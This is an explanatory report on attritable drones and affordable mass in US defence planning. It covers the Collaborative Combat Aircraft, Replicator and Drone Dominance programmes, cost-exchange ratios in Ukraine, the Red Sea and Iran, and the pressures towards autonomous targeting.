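# Attritable weapons and affordable mass: cheap drones in quantity and the push towards autonomous weapons

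## What are attritable weapons and affordable mass, and what has the United States bought?

Attritable weapons are uncrewed aircraft, boats and vehicles cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them in combat. Affordable mass is the doctrine of getting combat power from many such systems instead of a few expensive ones. American defence planners took up the idea in the 2010s, mainly with China in mind. The war in Ukraine, where the two sides now build millions of small drones a year, made it more urgent. By 2026 the Pentagon was requesting more than $50 billion for it.

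Advocates say that cheap weapons in large numbers put the defender at a cost disadvantage. Some of them, and many critics, also expect that no military can manage so many weapons without letting them choose their own targets. Both claims depend on which weapons count as "attritable" or "affordable mass" and on how many have been built rather than only budgeted for.

### What the words mean

The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes attritable systems as comparatively cheap ones with which the Pentagon tolerates a greater risk of loss. An attritable aircraft may fly repeatedly for years, but planners don't depend on getting it back. Expendable weapons fly only once. They include missiles and one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they strike.

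Pentagon officials call platforms "exquisite" when they are highly capable, expensive and few in number, like stealth fighters or aircraft carriers. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* praises the "exquisite systems" that US forces used in 2026 but criticizes the lack of depth in munitions stocks.

A cheap weapon is not necessarily autonomous. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose its targets and attack them by itself after someone has switched it on. A small quadcopter carrying a grenade costs very little, but it is not autonomous in this sense if a pilot wearing video goggles steers it until impact. A hundred of these drones, each flown by its own pilot, are also not a swarm as the Congressional Research Service uses the term, because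 the machines in a swarm coordinate with one another to carry out a mission. The Service's briefing adds that fielding swarms would probably require further advances in artificial intelligence or networking.

### From cheap jets to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because aircraft cost so much to develop, buy and operate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)*. As aircraft become more expensive, the fleet gets smaller and each loss removes a larger share of it. Designers respond by adding more protection, which raises the price again.

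Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a solution in *The Coming Swarm* (2014). He argued that if vehicles carry no crew, designers can give up some protection and spend the savings on building more of them. The enemy then has more targets to find and hit, and losing any one leaves most of the force intact.

In 2016 the Air Force Research Laboratory hired the drone maker Kratos to build a low-cost attritable jet, with a target price of $2 million to $3 million. The resulting aircraft, the XQ-58 Valkyrie, first flew in 2019. Another laboratory project, Skyborg, worked on piloting software that engineers could move from one type of drone to another. Boeing's Australian arm and the Royal Australian Air Force developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed aircraft.

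The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme combines these ideas. It is the Air Force's programme for uncrewed jets that accompany fighters and take direction from their pilots. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Air Force envisions using them for air-to-air combat, strikes on ground targets, electronic warfare (jamming and deceiving enemy electronics), targeting and reconnaissance. The aircraft would enlarge the fighter fleet and reduce the risk to pilots.

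It would also cost far more than the Valkyrie's designers had intended. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary until January 2025, said a CCA should cost around $25 million per airframe. Shephard's *Focus on economy over capability highlights the cost imperative for CCA success* traces that figure to the service's belief that it needs mass to compete with an equal opponent and can only afford mass that is economical to buy and run. That reasoning helps to explain why Air Force officials came to prefer "affordable mass" to "attritable". The newer phrase means buying many aircraft at a bearable price, but doesn't imply that the service could easily accept losing any particular one.

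A $25 million jet can still be called attritable when compared with a crewed fighter. Kendall put the price at roughly a third of a crewed fighter's, so losing ten would cost about as much as losing three fighters, with no pilots dead or captured. The label fits less well when losses are compared with the size of the fleet, since ten losses would be a tenth of the first hundred aircraft, and no factory replaces jets as fast as Ukrainian workshops replace quadcopters. *CCA Sticker Shock* (Sharp, 2025) also calls it a mistake to discuss CCA costs strictly as a price per airframe, because buying one copy is only part of what a weapon costs its owner. A CCA is best understood as a cheaper fighter that commanders can send into places where they would hesitate to send a person, though they would still want it back.

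CCA production has only just begun. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded its first CCA production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). It bought the autonomy software separately from the airframes, as Skyborg had. Six vendors will compete to supply that software, according to Air Force Materiel Command. In July an Anduril YFQ-44A fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target in a test where, the command said, humans kept oversight of weapon release. By the end of that month the first Ohio-built aircraft had left Anduril's line and General Atomics had started manufacturing its FQ-42A (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*).

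The fleet is still a plan. Defense Daily's *USAF Looks To Have Analysis On Numbers, Unit Cost Goals For CCA* gave an estimate of 100 to 150 aircraft by 2029, out of an eventual 1,000 to 2,000, before the Air Force had settled its unit cost goals. In September 2026 the Air Force raised its near-term goal to at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). At Kendall's price, 500 airframes alone would cost $12.5 billion.

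### Replicator

CCA follows the usual path of an aircraft programme, which takes years to get from the idea to the first squadron. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, wanted something faster. On 28 August 2023 she announced the Replicator Initiative, which was to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems across air, land, sea and other domains within 18 to 24 months. She presented it as an answer to the Chinese military's advantage in mass: "more ships, more missiles, more forces". According to the Congressional Research Service, spreading combat power over many cheap systems makes it harder for an enemy to knock out, and may force that enemy to fire interceptors that cost much more than the drones they destroy.

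According to *Move Fast and Scale*, an insider account by Hicks and her speechwriter (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), the main target was an old weakness in American procurement, the gap between a working prototype and production in quantity. People in the trade call this gap a valley of death. Drones suited the purpose because the services had neglected them for decades and one Chinese company, DJI, had all but cornered the market in small commercial ones.

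Replicator drew on systems that the services were already developing and did not create a new office or programme. The services nominated systems, Hicks and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chose among them, and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, cleared obstacles. Officials ran approvals in parallel instead of one after another. They confirmed the requirement on a secure call with everyone involved, rather than passing a memo from office to office for weeks as usual. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after her speech, and the first deliveries followed in May 2024.

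The Pentagon kept most of the list secret. The Congressional Research Service names AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X, and Performance Drone Works' C-100 among the confirmed selections, along with unspecified drone boats and counter-drone systems. Anduril's Dive-LD, an undersea vehicle, was reportedly on the list too. Seven more companies supplied software for autonomy and for command and control. The label "attritable" covered both the Ghost-X, a reusable reconnaissance drone, and the Switchblade, a loitering munition that circles until its operator finds a target and then dives into it. By any strict definition, the Switchblade is expendable rather than attritable.

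Hicks put Replicator's cost at about $1 billion over two years. The public record shows a request to move $300 million of existing fiscal 2023 funds to the programme, $200 million that Congress appropriated for fiscal 2024 and $500 million that the Pentagon requested for fiscal 2025. Those figures add up to $1 billion, but the first two overlap. Hicks and Sherman explain that Senate appropriators cancelled the accounts the Pentagon had offered up and put the money into the fiscal 2024 act, rather than wait for the slow review of the transfer. The act's stated figure of "more than $200,000,000" deliberately understated the total. Congress then passed no regular defence appropriation for fiscal 2025, but a separate spending act of July 2025 included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, which appears to have replaced the money the Pentagon had requested.

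The exact count is classified, but public evidence suggests that the military had fielded hundreds of systems by the August 2025 deadline. The Congressional Research Service takes that number from a former defence official. Hicks and Sherman quote a former officer of the Defense Innovation Unit (quite possibly the same man), who said that when he left in June 2025 "hundreds" had reached the troops and "thousands more" were on contract. A *Washington Times* review in November, quoted by DroneXL (2026), also concluded that Replicator "seems to have fielded only hundreds, not thousands".

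Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had predicted this in October 2023, when he told a House hearing that the acquisition system was "simply not capable" of meeting such timelines, except in very limited circumstances. Industry executives complained anonymously to *Politico* that the effort was disorganised and confusing. Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman, feared that the drones would take money from long-range anti-ship missiles, and the Congressional Research Service asked whether small systems had enough range to be useful in the Pacific.

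Hicks and Sherman answer that the initiative was on track when they left office in January 2025 and may have met its goal since, though they "cannot say for sure". They blame some of the public frustration on secrecy, which they chose in order to keep details from China. They also claim a larger success in the awards to more than 30 companies, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry, and in the further $4 billion to $8 billion that they estimate Congress put into the same kinds of weapon in July 2025.

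The critics have the better case on the deadline. Hicks chose a public number and a date, two months was a short time to go from hundreds to thousands, and even Pete Hegseth, the current defense secretary, praised Replicator only for "enormous strides toward" the goal. The claim that Replicator opened the way for later programmes is harder to test. Hegseth has pursued the same goal with much more money, but three years of footage from Ukraine could also have persuaded him to do so.

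The Pentagon did continue Replicator's method beyond its first target. In September 2024 Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, focused Replicator 2 on defence against small drones, chiefly at important bases and places where many troops gather. In August 2025 Hegseth moved that work to the new Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which announced its first Replicator 2 purchase the following January. The original initiative went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, a new division under Special Operations Command.

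### Drone dominance

The present policy dates from Hegseth's July 2025 memo, "Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance", which treats small drones as consumables, closer to ammunition than to aircraft. The Pentagon had thus moved small drones from attritable to expendable. The change matters because a unit that has to account for every airframe as lasting property will be slow to train with it and even more reluctant to risk losing it.

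In December 2025 the Army announced that $1 billion would pay for about 340,000 small drones over two years, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). That is about $2,900 each, so the price of one CCA would buy about 8,500 of them.

The Drone Dominance Program buys in rounds called Gauntlets. Companies bring their drones to an Army base, military operators fly them, and the best performers receive orders. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that Gauntlet 1, at Fort Benning in Georgia, led to orders for approximately 30,000 drones. In Gauntlet 2, at Fort Carson in Colorado, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone. All 11 types in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 per cent of the drones in the first round had reached 10. The Pentagon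 plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, and two more full rounds are to come. Harper puts the overall target at more than 200,000 drones by 2027, well below the 340,000 in the original announcement.

Deliveries have lagged behind orders. The contracts for Gauntlet 1 called for half the drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. According to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026), the programme's tracker showed 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered as delivered on 25 August 2026, more than five months after the competition ended. Harper gives a larger total of 30,000 ordered, and neither account explains the difference. Three of the 11 companies had finished delivering. Drones from three firms were still awaiting inspection, so troops could use fewer than the 13,440 delivered.

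Roblin's explanation is a shortage of parts, which for now limits American drone numbers more than money or assembly does. Russian and Ukrainian factories use cheap Chinese motors, batteries, chips and sensors. US law bars these from American military drones, and suppliers outside China don't yet make enough of them. Programme officials knew this and meant the orders to create demand that would draw in new suppliers. If this works, the first rounds will have helped create a supply chain as well as supplying drones.

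DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon asked for up to $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, which DefenseScoop (2026) calculated as an increase of more than 24,000 per cent. Other accounts put the request at $53.6 billion. Part of the increase is consolidation, since a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the sum covers "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. Oliverio's breakdown supports this, with only $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems. The rest includes $14.4 billion for defences against them, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack, $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy (software that lets machines work together) and $4.3 billion for personnel and institutional systems.

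The Congressional Research Service found that almost the whole Drone Dominance request was mandatory funding, which would have to come through reconciliation. This process lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority, outside the annual defence appropriation. In June the Pentagon was ready to consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect drone funding if reconciliation failed, according to Smith (2026) in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*. In October Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems. Oliverio treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion but adds that it is unclear from the budget documents whether it is the same money. The two sums probably overlap, since so much of the earlier request already depended on reconciliation, and adding them to reach $100 billion would be a mistake.

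Congress has offered much less. The House Appropriations Committee included $1 billion for DAWG and $1.4 billion for Task Force 401 in its fiscal 2027 bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee recommended more for drones and counter-drone technology within a larger defence total, but said that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would achieve none of its priorities. On 23 November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation (Beinart 2026, *Coons*). The year's appropriations were still unsettled.

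Hegseth has begun to build an organisation to match the scale of the request. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts and have some of the powers of an armed service (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A one-year team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command. It is led by Owen West, on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief.

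A new combatant command needs legislation, which Congress has not passed. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the team's memo of 30 November, which nonetheless sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a candidate for commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress does not act. The memo gives the command's approved mission as building and sustaining cheap uncrewed forces at scale "while winning the cost exchange".

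## Do cheap weapons in quantity win the cost exchange?

The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender spends to stop an attack, divided by what the attacker spent on it. Suppose an air defence battery fires two $2 million interceptors at a $50,000 drone. The defender has spent $4 million, so the ratio is 80 to 1 in the attacker's favour.

If the drone was heading for a $100 million radar, the interceptors are still worth firing as long as they cut the chance of losing it by more than four percentage points. But twenty-five such engagements cost the defender as much as the radar, while the attacker has spent $1.25 million and can send more drones.

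A cheaper interceptor can reverse the ratio. If an interceptor drone costs $5,000 and succeeds half the time, each kill costs $10,000 on average, a ratio of 1 to 5 in the defender's favour. That average assumes there is time for a second and perhaps a third shot. A defender with time for only one shot lets half the drones through, and stopping 94 per cent of them takes up to four shots at each. Even four interceptors would cost only $20,000, so a defender may find it harder to get enough early warning than to pay for the interceptors.

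Dividing a weapon's unit price by its success rate likewise gives the attacker's cost per hit. If only one in ten of those $50,000 drones gets through, each hit costs $500,000, and a more expensive missile that usually gets through may cost less per hit.

### When numbers beat quality

The mathematical case for mass goes back to Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who modelled air combat during the First World War. Let A and B be the numbers on each side, and let each unit destroy enemy units at rate a for the first side and b for the second. Then dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA. The quantity aA² − bB² stays constant during the fight, so the side whose kill rate multiplied by the square of its initial numbers is larger wins. Two hundred drones fighting 100 equally good ones would destroy them all and have about 173 left. The smaller force would need drones that kill four times as fast to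 be evenly matched. For a buyer with a fixed budget, halving the unit price therefore produces a stronger force unless the kill rate falls by three-quarters or more.

Lanchester's square law holds only if every unit can find an enemy, aim at it and move on to another when that one is destroyed. If both sides fire blindly into an area, or meet in a series of duels, strength grows only in proportion to numbers. The law also fits one-way attack drones badly, because they don't shoot at the defenders on the way in, and each drone and interceptor can be used only once. In that kind of fight, the attacker needs to send more drones than the number of interceptors the defender can fire in time.

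Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, simulated something closer to a real swarm battle. Attacking drones flew towards a valuable target and swerved around the defending drones sent to meet them, while both sides shot at whichever enemy was nearest. The number of defenders needed to stop the attack rose in direct proportion to the number of attackers, but only with the 0.6 power of the attackers' relative rate of fire. Doubling the number of attackers therefore doubled the number of defenders needed, while doubling the attackers' rate of fire multiplied it by about 1.5. In Lanchester's form, this makes a force's strength proportional to its quality multiplied by its numbers raised to the power of about 1.7, which is between his linear and square laws.

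Once the defenders' weapons fell below a critical range, the attacking swarm behaved as if it were at least ten times larger, and in some runs far more than that. Making up the difference with extra short-range defenders would be very expensive. Clark and colleagues also compare two defending drones, one with twice the rate of fire and the other with one and a half times the range. Against 50 attackers, their formula calls for about 99 of the fast-firing type or 83 of the long-range type, so the long-range type is the better purchase if it costs less than about 20 per cent more. Saving money on range can therefore make the whole defence more expensive. These results come from one scenario with simplified flight and weapons, and nobody has yet checked them against real drones.

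### Ukraine

Ukraine has tested mass on a far larger scale than any simulation. Fried's *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* gives an estimate of 10,000 drones used per day, or more than 3.5 million a year. A basic first-person-view (FPV) drone, flown through video goggles, costs around $500. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their targets. At that rate, each hit costs roughly $1,250 to $2,500. Destroying an armoured vehicle may take several hits, since one often only disables it, but even ten hits would cost far less than a tank.

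Watling and Reynolds also attributed 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small drones, a high share for a weapon that usually misses. This seems at odds with earlier scepticism about drones. Antonio Calcara and his co-authors argued in 2022 that drones had not revolutionised war. They studied Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and found that drones were vulnerable to air defences and jamming and needed support from other forces to be effective. In their view, air warfare was still a contest between hiding and finding, and a side that did either badly would suffer for it.

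*Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), by Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, came to a milder version of the same conclusion. Drones had transformed the battlefield in Ukraine by making it hard to gather troops or surprise the enemy, but their most important job was still to find targets for artillery. Even large numbers of small drones could not match an artillery barrage, and they were no harder to shoot down than crewed aircraft. Both sides accepted the losses because replacements were cheap, and they preferred buying more drones to protecting each one against jamming.

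The claim about artillery has held up least well, since drones now do much of the destruction themselves. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, calls the change a revolution. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) say Ukraine's drone forces contributed significantly to halting the invasion. But Pettyjohn's explanation for why drones had not given either side a decisive edge has held up well. Drones use commercial parts, so each side soon copies what the other invents. Both armies can buy these cheap weapons in the millions, which makes attacking expensive for both.

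Long-range strikes have followed a similar course. Analysts usually estimate that Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136, which carries a warhead hundreds of miles, costs $20,000 to $50,000. Ukraine could not afford to fire a Patriot missile at every one, so it used gun trucks as the first line of defence and saved its best missiles to stop ballistic and cruise missiles and drones about to hit something critical. Ukrainian firms have since built large numbers of interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each, which brings the 1 to 5 example close to real prices. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia has kept changing its drone in response. One newer version has a jet engine, which makes it harder for propeller-driven interceptors to catch but also more expensive, so cheap defences can raise the cost of attacking.

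### The Red Sea and Iran

American forces entered this contest with the wrong interceptors. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, list what each round costs in 2025 dollars. Dividing those prices by the cost of a Shahed gives the following ratios for a single shot:

| Interceptor | Price per round | Against a $50,000 Shahed | Against a $20,000 Shahed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
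| APKWS II guided rocket | $24,900 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Coyote interceptor drone | $126,500 | 2.5 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 |
| Stinger missile | $480,000 | 9.6 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | $1,370,000 | 27 to 1 | 69 to 1 |
| Patriot PAC-3 missile | $4,187,000 | 84 to 1 | 209 to 1 |
| Navy SM-6 missile | $5,950,000 | 119 to 1 | 298 to 1 |

Guns are cheaper still. The Army's land-based Phalanx fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, so at $80 a round, one second of fire costs $4,000 to $6,000. Its drawback is its short range. By the time a target is close enough for the gun to engage, there may be no chance to try anything else.

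Between November 2023 and January 2025, US forces shot down an estimated 480 drones that the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement controlling much of Yemen, had launched over the Red Sea. The Navy fired 240 air defence missiles during the campaign, which cost more than $1 billion. It normally fires about two rounds at each incoming missile and starts with its longest-range weapon, which leaves time to try again. Navy leaders told critics that cost was secondary when ships and sailors were at risk. They were right, at least about whether to fire. A destroyer is worth far more than a few SM-6 missiles, and no Houthi weapon directly damaged a US warship during the campaign.

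They were less right about the campaign as a whole. The navy secretary called the remaining stocks "dangerously low", and a ship at sea can't easily reload its missile tubes. Crews and pilots looked for cheaper methods, including five-inch guns and guided rockets fired from F-16s. The United States also bombed more than 1,000 targets in Yemen before the Houthis agreed to a ceasefire in May 2025. The Houthis had won the exchange of drones for interceptors by a wide margin, but the cost ratio doesn't account for an opponent's attacks on the launchers.

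On land, soldiers from the Army's 10th Mountain Division shot down 93 of about 115 drones fired at eight bases in the Middle East, or around 80 per cent. Most attacks involved one or two drones, and the largest was five drones arriving 15 minutes apart. At another outpost, Tower 22 in Jordan, one drone got through, killing three soldiers and wounding 40. The Coyote interceptor was the most reliable defence, but the Army had bought only 172 in fiscal 2022 and 203 in 2023. The Pentagon had also spent $3.3 billion over ten years on lasers and microwave weapons, which are expected to cost very little per shot, but had not brought any into full operational use.

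A defence can also be expensive even when each shot is cheap. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that protecting 100 sites from small drones would cost about $7.4 billion, plus $500 million a year in operating costs. That is about $74 million a site before any attack. The defender has to equip every site because the attacker can choose which one to strike.

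The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 used up interceptors much faster. The Congressional Budget Office put the war's cost at about $38 billion and found that it had depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors, according to Oliverio (2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that American forces had 2,330 of the newest Patriot missiles before the war and used between 1,060 and 1,430 of them in the first 39 days. At $3.9 million each, those missiles cost $4.1 billion to $5.6 billion, or 11 to 15 per cent of the budget office's total. The United States can afford that, but it can't replace the missiles quickly because they take about three and a half years to deliver.

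A commentary for RUSI called the cost-exchange ratio "strategically ruinous" after 16 days of fighting, and POGO's *The American Military's Center of Gravity* stresses the disadvantage of US defensive munitions against Shaheds. The drain on stocks is beyond dispute, but it is weaker evidence about cheap drones than it seems, because the totals don't separate the interceptors fired at drones from those fired at ballistic missiles, which cost far more than a Shahed. Park notes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that there are no good alternatives to Patriot and THAAD, the Army's high-altitude interceptor, for stopping ballistic missiles. Much of the depletion may therefore come from firing expensive interceptors at expensive missiles.

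The United States still had just under 1,000 Patriot and about 250 THAAD interceptors in July, so one account's claim that the defenders ran out of interceptors before the attackers ran out of drones is also too strong. Park judges that the air defence campaign largely succeeded, with high interception rates, although the attacks that got through caused casualties and extensive damage to bases. Some Gulf states came closer to running out. Fox News cites estimates from the Jewish Institute for National Security of America that Bahrain may have used up to 87 per cent of its Patriots, and the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait about 75 per cent.

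The cost exchange also went against the Americans when they attacked. They lost dozens of MQ-9 Reapers, large reusable drones that cost about $30 million each (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon to explore cheaper replacements for the MQ-9 Reaper*). Even two dozen would have cost $720 million, and the Air Force has only about 135. No crew died in them, an advantage over losing fighters, but removing the pilot had not made the aircraft cheap enough to lose at that rate.

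In response, the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a Massed Modular Aircraft, which would fly in large enough numbers to absorb heavy losses. Each aircraft should carry at least 2,800 pounds, about three-quarters of the Reaper's load, and have a combat range of 2,300 nautical miles. One operator would control several aircraft. The unit wants the first 20 ready in fiscal 2031 and has not set a price.

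The unit expects constant flights to make an enemy "burn through expensive anti-aircraft missiles", but it also justifies the project by warning that anti-aircraft weapons are becoming cheaper. If an enemy can bring down a multimillion-dollar drone with a much cheaper missile, sending more drones only increases the sender's costs. The new aircraft will have to cost a small fraction of what a Reaper does, and its range and payload will make that difficult.

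### At sea and across the Pacific

Ukraine's clearest success with cheap weapons may have come at sea. It had almost no navy left, but it used drone boats and anti-ship missiles to deny Russia control of parts of the Black Sea. In February 2024 a group of Magura V5 drone boats, which cost roughly $250,000 to $300,000 each, sank the missile corvette *Ivanovets*. Warships are unusually favourable targets for cheap weapons because they cost at least tens of millions of dollars, take years to replace and can't take cover as ground forces can.

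The US Navy has had more trouble with drone boats than Ukraine has. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a test off California one boat stalled and another ran into it and jumped over its deck. In a separate test, a support boat capsized and its captain fell into the sea. These are failures of an immature technology, and the Navy may well fix them. But Ukraine's boats operated over the distances of the Black Sea, and their crews had two years of war in which to improve them. A fleet operating across the Pacific would place much greater demands on its boats.

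American planners have nonetheless taken the Black Sea as a model for Taiwan. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the region, spoke of turning the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to delay a Chinese invasion. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) turns the idea into a plan for Taiwan's own forces. They would use thousands of drones in the air, on the water and underwater, together with artillery, mines and mobile air defences, to strike the invaders when they were most exposed, during the crossing and the landing. War on the Rocks' *Hellscape Taiwan* (2026) describes a scenario in which underwater drones strike first, 80 kilometres offshore, hitting troop transports and scattering the formation. Waves of cheap one-way drones then arrive with decoys and anti-ship cruise missiles, so that the Chinese crews have to deal with all of them at once.

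The plan suits Taiwan because the enemy has to come within reach, but most American forces would start from much farther away. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) warns that drones with the range and endurance to fight across the Pacific "will inevitably cost more" than those used in Ukraine. A longer flight needs more fuel and a larger airframe. A more expensive drone can then seem worth protecting, and the added protection raises its price again, as happened with crewed fighters. The Air Force's $25 million uncrewed jets show how expensive drones can become. Storing short-range drones on Taiwan before a war would avoid part of the problem, but CNAS notes that this carries geostrategic risk.

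China would be fighting close to home and has the larger drone industry. Its military ordered one million one-way attack drones in 2024 for delivery by 2026, according to *Countering the Swarm*. A doctrine that Hicks presented as an answer to Chinese mass could therefore work better for China than for the United States. The war in Ukraine is also a warning, because Ukraine repeatedly invented new ways to use drones and Russia then copied them and built more drones.

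*Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) argues that "good enough" drones costing orders of magnitude less than present platforms could let the United States deter or defeat an enemy with larger forces, if the Pentagon changes how it trains, organises and buys. Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026) urges the Pentagon to resist a "drone-heavy strategy" and first decide which munitions it needs most, though the article welcomes an agreement to buy 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles. CNAS recommends a mix of many affordable long-range drones to find and strike targets and a few stealthy ones for the most dangerous airspace.

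The evidence favours a mixture of cheap drones and heavier weapons. Small drones have been devastating over short distances in Ukraine, and cheap raids can use up a defender's best missiles, but an attacker still needs heavier weapons to destroy hardened or distant targets. The balance may also shift as a war goes on. Pettyjohn and Campbell ran a planning exercise set 42 days into a war over Taiwan, when both sides had used up their most advanced long-range missiles and interceptors. Three teams of American planners had to protect scattered island bases against scripted Chinese drone attacks. On the small Japanese island of Yonaguni, their defences coped with the first two attacks because positions could cover one another. On Mindanao in the Philippines, where the air bases were about 100 miles apart, they had too few defences to cover every base.

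## Does mass push militaries to give weapons more autonomy?

Hitting a target with a single FPV drone takes three to six people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* lists a pilot for each drone in the mission, someone to watch the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload and a commander to decide whether to strike. It concludes that "software is the only way out".

The argument for that conclusion combines three pressures. Armies have too few operators, the enemy jams the radio links between operators and drones, and some attacks arrive too quickly for a person to decide on each target. These pressures favour different kinds of autonomy:

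| What the software does | What a person still does | Main pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight: steers, navigates, avoids collisions | Picks the target and controls or approves the strike | Too few operators; jamming of satellite navigation |
| Terminal guidance: steers the last part of the flight | Picks the target | Jamming close to the target |
| Target choice: finds something to attack and attacks it | Sets the area, the time and the type of target | Jamming before anyone has seen the target; too little time |

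### Operators, jamming and time

Suppose a supervisor needs 30 seconds to review and approve a proposed strike. Each supervisor can then approve 20 strikes in ten minutes, so a force that wants to send 1,000 drones at separate targets in that time needs 50 supervisors to approve the strikes one by one. It could reduce the number of approvals by letting the drones choose their own targets. It could also let each approval cover a group of ten targets, such as a column of trucks, and manage with five supervisors, or spread the attack over an hour and manage with nine.

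Flying 1,000 drones by hand at once would take 1,000 pilots. Software that flies the drones but leaves each strike to one of 50 supervisors saves 950 people, and letting it choose the targets as well saves 50 more at most. A shortage of operators is a strong reason to automate flight and a much weaker one to automate target choice. American firms are selling systems that automate flight and keep a human in charge. Anduril, for example, advertises "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator".

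The number of supervisors needed depends heavily on the assumption that each check takes 30 seconds. If a proper check takes three minutes, the same attack needs about 300 supervisors, and a commander who has only 50 will be tempted to shorten the check. Approvals can already come at a demanding pace. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the AI model Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds.

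Unlike mass, jamming can cut a drone off from its operator. Most drones need a continuous link to a person who flies them, finds the target and triggers the strike, and hills, distance and the curvature of the Earth can also break that link. Many links fail just before impact, because armies put jammers near what they most want to protect and drones often lose radio contact as they dive at a target. By then the pilot has usually picked a target, so terminal guidance is enough to finish the attack.

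If the link fails before the pilot has seen anything to attack, the drone must either abort or find a target by itself. This is the best argument for letting a cheap drone choose its own target, but it applies mainly to targets that move. A long-range drone can fly to the coordinates of a refinery that a planner picked the day before. It needs a way to navigate when the enemy jams satellite signals, but it doesn't need to recognise or choose a target.

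Defenders have the least time to decide. If drones approach at 180 kilometres an hour and radar detects them 10 kilometres away, the defender has 200 seconds, enough for one supervisor to approve six interceptions. A raid of 20 drones would need four supervisors, and the longer they took to decide, the less time they would have for a second shot. Navies automated this decision long before drones became cheap. The Phalanx gun can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself once its crew has switched it to automatic.

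Attackers can usually choose when to strike, so they have less need to hurry, except against targets that are detectable only briefly, such as radars that crews can switch off. Israel's Harpy drone has hunted radars since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Both the Phalanx and the Harpy let software choose targets decades before Pentagon officials spoke of affordable mass.

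### Evidence from Ukraine

Watling and Reynolds estimate that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPVs fail to reach their targets. This includes failures from pilot error, bad weather and faulty parts, so the share lost to jamming is smaller, but the estimate doesn't measure it.

Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote *Defining Autonomy*, estimated in an earlier CSIS study (March 2025) that terminal guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, so a unit needed one or two drones for each target instead of eight or nine. These figures don't come from a controlled trial, and units may give guided drones to their better pilots or use them in easier conditions. Bondar's hit rate without terminal guidance is also lower than Watling and Reynolds's, but even half the gain she reports would be large.

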